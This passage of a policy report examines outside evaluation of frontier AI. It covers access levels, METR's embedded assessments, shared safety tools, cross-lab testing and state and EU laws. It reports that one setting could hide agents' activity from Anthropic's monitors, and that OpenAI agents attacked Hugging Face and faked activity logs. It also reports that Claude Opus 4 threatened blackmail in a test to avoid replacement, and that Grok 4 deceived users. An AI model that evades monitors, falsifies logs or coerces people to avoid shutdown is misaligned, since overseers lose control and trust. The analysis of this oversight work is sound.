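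Since March 2026, a few private evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Each did so at the company's invitation, on terms that needed the company's approval.

### What an evaluator needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

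An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model prompts and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the whole model and retrain it. If a model doesn't explain how to grow a virus when prompted, a black-box evaluator may not know whether it lacks the ability or is refusing. An evaluator who can retrain the model can make it less likely to refuse and then ask again.

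Evaluators can more easily find what a developer's own tests missed if they have information about those tests. They also need time to repair faulty tests and run them again, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The paper combines these parts into three access levels in an attempt to define "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice requires but does not define.

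| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large improvement in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

More access makes a test more rigorous but gives an evaluator more to leak or misuse. Next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size, and a version without safeguards could help someone plan a cyberattack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in stressing such risks, but attackers do target evaluators. In August 2026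 METR disclosed that someone had stolen one of its access keys for public models and that attackers had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Developers can reduce these risks without refusing access. For example, they can issue accounts that expire, or let evaluators run white-box tests through a controlled connection without receiving the model's weights.

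None of the three levels covers freedom to publish, so an evaluator could have white-box access for months and still be unable to tell anyone what it found.

### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of METR's work with the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI.

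METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its confidential information METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, unlike in some earlier arrangements.

A company could also withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as it had not yet approved the release of any confidential information. It could remove or anonymise its own confidential information, and METR noted this explicitly only when it considered the removals highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says it lost some interesting supporting details this way.

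METR stands by its conclusions, but it also acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it rarely contested redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

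It is reasonable for an evaluator to leave out a weak claim. But if evaluators are more cautious about unflattering claims than flattering ones, every company looks a little better than it should. Without comparisons between companies, customers also can't tell which one is most careful, so they can't reward it.

### How silent exit biases the public record

Suppose ten companies agree to reviews, and evaluators find serious problems at four of them. Two of those four read their private reports and withdraw before publication. The public sees eight reports, two of which describe serious problems, so the rate appears to be 25% instead of 40%, even if every published report is accurate.

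Researchers could count the American health plans that stopped publishing their scores, but they can't count AI companies that silently withdraw from an evaluation. Readers of METR's report know which four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth began and withdrew. They also can't treat a company's absence as bad news, since the company may never have taken part. The same uncertainty protects silent firms in Dye's model.

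An evaluator who knows that a company may end the arrangement after reading a harsh private report has a reason to soften the report. The company's option to leave can therefore also influence a report when the company never uses it.

### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues count two such assessments that took place before the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised more in September 2026.

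The first took place at Anthropic in March, after an employee there suggested it. One METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The researcher found that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitors. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems.

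According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher needed only modest effort to disable or fool the monitors, but monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. The assessment was small and covered only some of the monitoring, and METR's account doesn't mention checking whether Anthropic's staff responded properly to alerts.

The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI let them return twice when the data proved inadequate.

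OpenAI's terms limited the investigators to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. According to Redwood Research, they could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how badly security was damaged, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. They also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. The records included about 1.2 million message-board entries, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

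Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the evaluators published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. They hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand and had no mandate to check its claims. Much of what the two documents say about the incident was therefore not independently investigated.

### What the promises had produced by December 2026

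Dario Amodei promised independent evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman followed with a promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies had begun to act on their promises by December.

| Made public in 2026 | Host | People inside | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One from METR | Three weeks | Part of its monitoring of AI agents |
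| August | OpenAI | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | Six days | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack |
| October | Anthropic | Six from METR | Ongoing | Risk assessments |
| October | OpenAI | One from METR, one from Redwood Research | Three weeks | Its monitoring of AI agents |
| November | OpenAI | Six from Apollo Research | Four months | Whether models try to undermine human control |

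Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, already knowing that METR might criticise it. This is encouraging evidence about whether companies suppress criticism and whether they continue to provide access after receiving it, although criticism of a company's reasoning is less damaging than a finding that its product is dangerous.

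OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges from September, and didn't mention Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports part of this criticism, since it describes the access as "scoped" and the project as a pilot. But Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

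Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessments. But METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work up to early November, includes none at companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI.

Giving evaluators access doesn't ensure that their work has much effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if developers give their findings little weight. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) similarly asks how to make the results useful.

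### What a host pays and gains

A developer that hosts evaluators has to vet them, equip them and supervise their access to sensitive systems, which takes time from security engineers and lawyers as well as safety staff. Tests on live systems can also set off false alarms or interrupt other people's work.

Evaluators may learn secrets that have nothing to do with their assessment, for example by overhearing a conversation. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. Under these restrictions, an evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who can move there directly.

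The legal risk of inviting an evaluator is harder to remove. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A court could likewise demand an evaluator's findings, a risk that a developer avoids if it never invites an evaluator.

In return, a developer may avoid an incident like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that after the attack it had temporarily slowed model development and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Evaluators who already know a company's systems can also investigate an incident sooner, and the company can give them deeper access on its own supervised computers than it would risk over the internet.

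These gains may not be enough to persuade a developer to host evaluators. Suppose hosting costs $3 million a year and makes a serious incident 2 percentage points less likely. An incident would cost the developer $100 million and other people $200 million. On average, hosting then saves the developer $2 million and everyone else $4 million. The total benefit is twice the cost, but the developer loses $1 million.

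### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, so donors can support at least one large evaluator.

METR does accept free use of companies' models. The analysis of the Hugging Face attack alone used about $400,000 in computing credits. If a company withdrew this support, METR's work could become much more expensive.

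Commercial evaluators need paying clients, and the most obvious client is the developer. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay evaluators. They also want evaluators to disclose financial ties and use standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient evaluator. They propose a waiting period for people moving between evaluators and developers, in either direction. American law already bars senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work with a bank they examined.

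A central fund, like the one that paid auditors in the Gujarat trial, would remove evaluators' fear of losing a fee but not their fear of losing access. METR received no fee from any of the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report, yet still held back to protect its relationships with them.

Readers also need to know how much an evaluator had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they could rule out serious deception. The lowest level is the best of current practice, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit body, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms, that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

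### Terms that would make withdrawal harder

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. If a developer refuses a request for information, it should give the evaluator its reasons. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response to the findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board. The contract would also protect evaluators from lawsuits over work within its scope.

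But the same paper mentions exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication, as one way to manage legal and reputational risk. Such a clause could undo most of the other protections.

Suppose Calder, the invented company, learns that a forthcoming report will cost it $5 million in sales. If it can withdraw from the assessment without the public knowing, it avoids the whole loss. If the evaluator announced the assessment at the start, customers will notice the withdrawal and suspect the worst, which might cost Calder $3 million. Calder would still withdraw, because that saves it $2 million, but it would stay if the report cost it less than $3 million. Announcing assessments in advance therefore keeps companies from withdrawing over mildly embarrassing reports, but they can still withdraw to avoid the most damaging ones.

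A stronger term would let Calder end the evaluator's access but not stop the evaluator from publishing what it had already found, except for narrowly defined secrets. Calder would then gain little by ending the arrangement, and its customers would know that it had done so.

Calder might respond by restricting access before the evaluator finds anything. If the evaluator had a right like Apollo's to describe the limits of its work publicly, it could at least report the restriction. The contract could also guarantee access for a fixed period and require long notice to end it early.

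Calder could still decline to renew the contract after a bad report. To discourage this, the two sides could agree on renewal before the evaluator delivers its findings. Governments could also help by requiring audits from the AI companies they buy from, as Brundage and colleagues propose. A developer that dropped its auditor could then lose government contracts.

Fewer companies may sign if the terms are strict, and those expecting the worst findings have the most reason to refuse. METR might have had fewer than four participants without the option of a silent exit. A law can require audits even of companies that would refuse to sign a contract. But unless the law also controls who chooses the auditor, a company could replace a critical auditor with a more lenient one.

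## Safety tools and test results that AI developers share

AI developers share a good deal by giving away tools and passing on warnings. A developer already knows what these contain, so sharing them is less risky than having an evaluator inside the company who may find something unexpected. But free tools need upkeep, and a developer can end most other kinds of sharing whenever it likes.

### Free testing tools and filters

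Anthropic's Petri tests how a model behaves in invented situations. One model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the rest of the scenario. Another, the judge, scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the company would have needed a similar tool even if it had never released Petri. AISI has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

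A company has a conflict of interest when it writes a test for both its own models and its rivals'. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each judged every conversation. This makes biased scoring less likely, but Anthropic still influenced the choice of scenarios. In May 2026, Anthropic passed development to a non-profit that specialises in evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), because it wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral. The move also means Petri no longer depends on Anthropic's priorities.

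OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of free models that filter content. A website writes its rules in ordinary language, and the model reads the rules alongside each message and decides whether the message breaks them. Most filters learn what to block from thousands of labelled examples, but a gaming forum could use one of these models to catch posts about cheating, then change its rules the next day without retraining the model.

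OpenAI had already built this approach for itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. The free version seems close in quality to the internal tool. In OpenAI's own tests on two public datasets, it did about as well on one and slightly worse on the other. OpenAI also acknowledged that the free version is slow and expensive to run on every post, and that a filter trained on enough good examples can still outperform it.

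The licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the models. OpenAI can stop improving them, but it can't take back copies that people already have. It was still adding material in March 2026, when *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made rules for protecting teenagers. Releasing the models probably helps OpenAI's business too, since a free filter makes its other free models more attractive to build on.

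In April 2025, Meta released Llama Guard 4, which checks text and images for unsafe content. But its licence requires the largest companies to ask Meta for permission to use it, and Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* states that Meta may grant this "in its sole discretion".

Llama Guard also shows how a free tool can be neglected when its maker changes direction. Meta built its safety tools around its Llama models. In April 2026 it released a proprietary model, Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described as a clean break from Llama. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that by August Meta was promising free models again. At that point, Meta's developer site still listed Llama Guard 4, apparently without a successor.

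Groq, a company that runs other developers' models for its customers, told them in February 2026 that it would drop Llama Guard 4 in 23 days. Groq's *Model Deprecation* recommends gpt-oss-safeguard, a free replacement from another developer. Customers could also run Llama Guard on their own computers. Having several suppliers can therefore make free tools more dependable, even if no supplier promises to continue offering its tool.

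### A publicly funded alternative

AISI's Inspect, the free software for running evaluations, doesn't depend on any developer's product plans. AISI released it in May 2024, and more than 240 people have since contributed to it. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and Anthropic built Petri on it, as The Decoder notes.

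| Tool | What it does | Who looks after it | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | Tests models for deception and other bad behaviour | Meridian Labs | Version 3.0 in May 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Filters content using written rules | OpenAI | Rules for protecting teenagers in March 2026 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Filters unsafe text and images | Meta | Still on Meta's site in August 2026, 16 months after release |
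| Inspect | Runs evaluations and records the results | AISI and outside contributors | New release in September 2026 |

Public funding can run short too. Inspect Evals is a companion collection of ready-made tests, which the non-profit Arcadia Impact maintains under contract to AISI. In September 2025 its team had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff and asked AISI to pay for three. Because of a tight budget and a new tax requirement, AISI's three-month, £53,000 contract covered only 1.2. The team expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer bug reports and proposed changes promptly.

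CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND all used the collection, but AISI's contract and Arcadia's own money paid for most of its upkeep. Users who didn't trust a test's code checked it themselves, so several organisations repeated the same work. They would all have benefited if someone had paid for proper checks, just as developers would all benefit from the shared test suite that none would build alone. Arcadia raised the $50,000 it requested from donors, and the collection later grew from about 90 tests to more than 200. One donor, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, thought the work deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars from a larger funder.

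### Testing a rival's models

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. A rival has less reason to be lenient than an evaluator who hopes the developer will hire them again. But each company was also waiting for the other's report, which gave it some reason to be polite.

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the other access to its models with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four of the models that then powered ChatGPT. All of these models were already on sale, so neither company's findings could delay a launch. The exchange also took little effort, since both companies used tests they already had, and OpenAI (2025) found the tests straightforward to run.

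Anthropic and OpenAI each published some unflattering findings about the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse, and that they sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI found Claude generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In OpenAI's tests of whether models make up facts, Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made it less useful. OpenAI also reported that Claude did best, slightly ahead of o3, at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them.

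OpenAI warned against sweeping comparisons between the companies' models, because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests with them in mind. By the time OpenAI published its findings, it had released GPT-5, which it said improved on several of the weaknesses found in the tests. The findings were therefore less embarrassing for OpenAI and less useful to anyone choosing a model.

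The two companies' cooperation had limits. On 1 August 2025, about four weeks before they published, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool while testing GPT-5, which Anthropic said violated its terms. OpenAI replied that such access allowed standard comparisons and safety improvements. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* adds that the access belonged to a different team at OpenAI, and that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba considered the cutoff unrelated to the companies' cooperation. Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

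Even so, the dispute shows why such arrangements are fragile. A company can use access to a rival's model to look for dangers or to learn how to beat it, and the rival has to judge which it is doing. No second exchange seems to have become public.

Developers can still test rivals' models as ordinary customers. In January 2026 Anthropic published Petri results for several companies' models, including the finding that xAI's Grok 4 deceived users more than the others did. This testing doesn't need an agreement, so it may last longer than an exchange. But the tester has to work with the safeguards in place and can't start until the model is on sale.

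### Warnings between competitors

Sharing a warning takes the six members of the Frontier Model Forum some staff time. In return, a member hears about attacks that might work on its own models, and sharing warnings reduces the chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry's reputation. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly also began using the Forum to share information about distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. They have a clear commercial interest in this, since a competitor can use distillation to copy their work cheaply.

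Outsiders can see who belongs to the Forum and read its reports, but not how many warnings each member sends or how quickly. Suppose a member discovers on 1 March that a jailbreak works on all six companies' models. It could warn the other five that day, or it could repair its own model first and warn them on 8 March, leaving their users exposed for another week. The public record would look the same either way. The Forum could make members' sharing easier to judge, without helping attackers, by publishing the number of warnings each year and the typical delay before a member sends one.

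Competition law limits what the members can do together. American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and courts can treat an exchange of prices or launch plans as evidence of such an agreement. Sharing technical warnings carries much less legal risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission stated that companies could share information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns if they did it properly. However, that statement was about cybersecurity in general and was made long before the Forum existed.

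The law is a bigger obstacle to using the Forum for enforcement. If members agreed not to release a model until it passed a certain test, a customer or regulator might argue that they had agreed to restrict supply. If they stopped sending warnings to a member that skipped its tests, that member might complain of a boycott. A court might accept either arrangement as reasonable, but the companies can't be sure in advance. So the Forum may be able to spread information but have little power to punish a member that tests carelessly.

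### Access for independent researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give researchers free credit for using their models. These programmes cost the companies little and can produce research they find useful. But free credit doesn't necessarily give a researcher permission to do the most valuable tests. A developer's terms of use typically forbid customers from trying to get round its safeguards, which is what red-teamers do. A company's monitoring software may not be able to distinguish a researcher from an attacker, and the company can suspend either one's account.

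AI companies have suspended the accounts of people who were testing in good faith. In late 2023 the image company Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of Reid Southen, a film artist who was showing that its software could reproduce images from well-known films. Southen was testing for copyright problems, not catastrophic risks, but a safety researcher would depend on the same kind of account. As with social media data, the research may embarrass the company that controls access.

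In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed legal and technical protections for researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts for their work. The protection against suspension matters because a researcher who loses access halfway through a study may never finish it. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

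The main objection to safe harbours is that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Companies could partly address this by having an independent body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance, but then the protection wouldn't cover an outsider who found a flaw by accident. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors and researchers who follow established best practices, and they warn against a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. Bommasani and colleagues also support safe harbours for outside evaluators, because these can reveal information that developers don't disclose.

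A company can offer this protection voluntarily, but it can usually change its terms of use whenever it likes. Only a law could also stop a prosecutor or another company from taking action against the researcher.

### Early access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered up to $100 million in credit for using the model, and another $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

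Access to the model is a club good, because Anthropic decides who gets it. But when a partner repairs a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update benefits. The programme probably cost Anthropic less than the headline figure, because Anthropic set the price of using the model. The programme also let some very large potential customers try the model, and Anthropic got favourable publicity for restricting access to it.

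By August both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This head start is valuable only if it goes to the defenders who need it. A developer is likely to think of large companies it already deals with before a small firm that makes software for hospitals. Even an established tester can be left out, as AISI was with Mythos 5.1. Repairs that partners make with a model will last, but partners have no right to early access to the next model.

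### Whether developers share tools more readily than bad news

Developers might share safety tools more readily than unfavourable test results, because a free tool reveals nothing embarrassing about the company that made it. Mistral's record fits this. It had not published its promised safety framework when Stelling and colleagues reviewed the industry in 2025, but in 2026 it released Shieldstral, a free filter for unsafe text and images. ROOST, a non-profit that develops free online safety tools, added Shieldstral to its collection. Most of the developers in Wan and colleagues' index also released models without publishing risk tests. Nobody has counted free safety tools in the same way, so the two rates can't be compared.

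Developers have published several results that reflect badly on their own models, though some of these are weaker evidence of openness than they look. Anthropic's Petri results, published in January 2026, showed that its recent models recognised that they were being tested much more often than Google's Gemini 3 Pro did. This is a weakness because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. But the same results put Claude Opus 4.5 level with GPT-5.2 as the best behaved overall, so Anthropic also had a strongly favourable result to publish.

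In October 2025 Anthropic also published a report on whether its models might act against people's interests, along with an independent review by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the models contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Publishing an outsider's review took some confidence, but the report's conclusion was fairly favourable to Anthropic.

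Every major AI company reported cybersecurity incidents in the summer of 2026, according to Axios. These disclosures were much more damaging, and they included the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. However, Hugging Face could have made that attack public itself, and a company has less choice about disclosing such an incident than about a bad test result that only its own staff have seen.

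A stronger counterexample is the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published the day it released the model in May 2025. In it, Anthropic reported that in a fictional test the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. No outsider had forced the disclosure, and it led to weeks of alarming headlines about Anthropic's new product. Anthropic may have expected candour to help its reputation as a careful developer, a benefit that a company without such a reputation might not get.

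Results about dangerous abilities are harder to classify. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, it was both disclosing a danger and advertising a very capable product. A finding that a company's safeguards don't work has no such appeal to customers. Counting both kinds of finding together as published "risks" would therefore make developers look more willing to share bad news than they are.

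## Laws and accords that require testing, reporting or audits

Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had less freedom to decide which test results to publish. A California law requires them to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers some of the same subjects.

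### Three state laws

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) as the first US law on frontier AI safety. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires each of these large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far external evaluators took part, which it can publish in a system card. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

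The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, as Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) explains. The amended version dropped that ban and adopted most of California's wording. None of the three state laws now bans a developer from releasing a model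 that it found dangerous in its own tests, but a developer that released one after promising in its framework not to would risk a fine.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adds some supervision by creating an office within the state's financial regulator, funded by the large developers. The office can require further reports without new legislation. California lets developers choose any reasonable schedule for reporting internal risks, but in New York the office must agree to the schedule.

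Illinois went further with SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the results. The auditor must describe its methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, so it can't quietly withdraw after seeing unfavorable findings, as companies could in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*.

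But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The developer also sends the state only the redacted version of the report.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as a move from transparency to verification. But the auditor checks whether a developer follows the law and its own framework, which is different from testing its models. Responsible Care's audits had a similar limit.

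### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to red-team and otherwise evaluate those models, secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

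The Commission can also demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market. No American state has comparable powers.

The Act doesn't specify in detail how to test a model. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice or show that they comply in some other way. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

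Signatories to that chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as well as testing the models themselves. The code's two main exceptions apply when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 working days. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer might also get no suitable applications because it offered unattractive terms.

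| Rule | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a framework; summarise risks at release; report critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney general, without routine audits | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
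| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly audit | An auditor the developer hires, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Test models, reduce risks and report serious incidents; external evaluation under the code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
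| White House accord | Form a safety team, hire an auditor and set control standards | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | None stated | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |

### Holding companies to their own frameworks

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover, including how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could probably meet the requirement on outsiders by writing that it consults them when it thinks this is useful.

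Suppose SB 53 covered Calder, the hypothetical company that promised outside testing of every "major" model. If Calder released a major model without that testing, it could face a fine. But it called its September update minor, so it could still have skipped the test. The law requires a new risk summary for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer sets its own criteria for what counts as substantial. Calder would at least have to publish those criteria in its framework, so outsiders could argue that the update met them.

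Calder could also weaken its promise. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. Read literally, the law would let Calder drop outside testing on 1 September, release the update on 2 September and announce the change on 1 October. A court might read the law more strictly.

Making a promise binding also gives a company a reason to promise less. Calder risks a fine if it promises ten tests and runs nine, but risks almost nothing if it promises tests "as appropriate". By June 2026, within six months of SB 53 taking effect, four leading developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. The timing may be a coincidence, because companies were already softening their frameworks in 2025 and mostly blamed competition.

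California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies subject to SB 53's main duties. A developer at the revenue threshold for those duties, $500 million a year, takes in that much about every 18 hours. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. A developer deciding whether to delay a valuable release for one more test would therefore have much more to fear from the European Commission than from California, if it expected both to enforce their rules.

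### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders can check only part of what developers do under SB 53. Frameworks and system cards are public, but incident reports and summaries of internal risks are confidential. California's first official report on incidents, which won't name companies, is due in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

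The state has no routine way to detect violations of SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law makes whistleblowing safer by banning retaliation against employees responsible for managing safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation.

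Two OpenAI releases allow a rough comparison of the company before and after SB 53. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and critics accused it of breaking its own safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog considered the release a violation of SB 53 and that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance". The two sides disagreed about when the framework required extra safeguards. OpenAI said it required them only if a model combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work on its own for long periods.

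The Midas Project made a similar complaint about Astra in September. Critics were now asking whether OpenAI had followed its framework, rather than whether a system card existed. This may be progress, but OpenAI had also published system cards for most of its important models before 2026, so a few releases can't show that the law changed its behaviour.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but a state emergency official told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under SB 53. Most of the incidents that must be reported under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category arguably applied, because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but the state didn't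 treat the attack that way.

California legislators had narrowed the law before passing it, limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York and Illinois use the same categories, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have led to a report either. But New York's new office could extend the reporting rules if it decided that doing so would improve safety.

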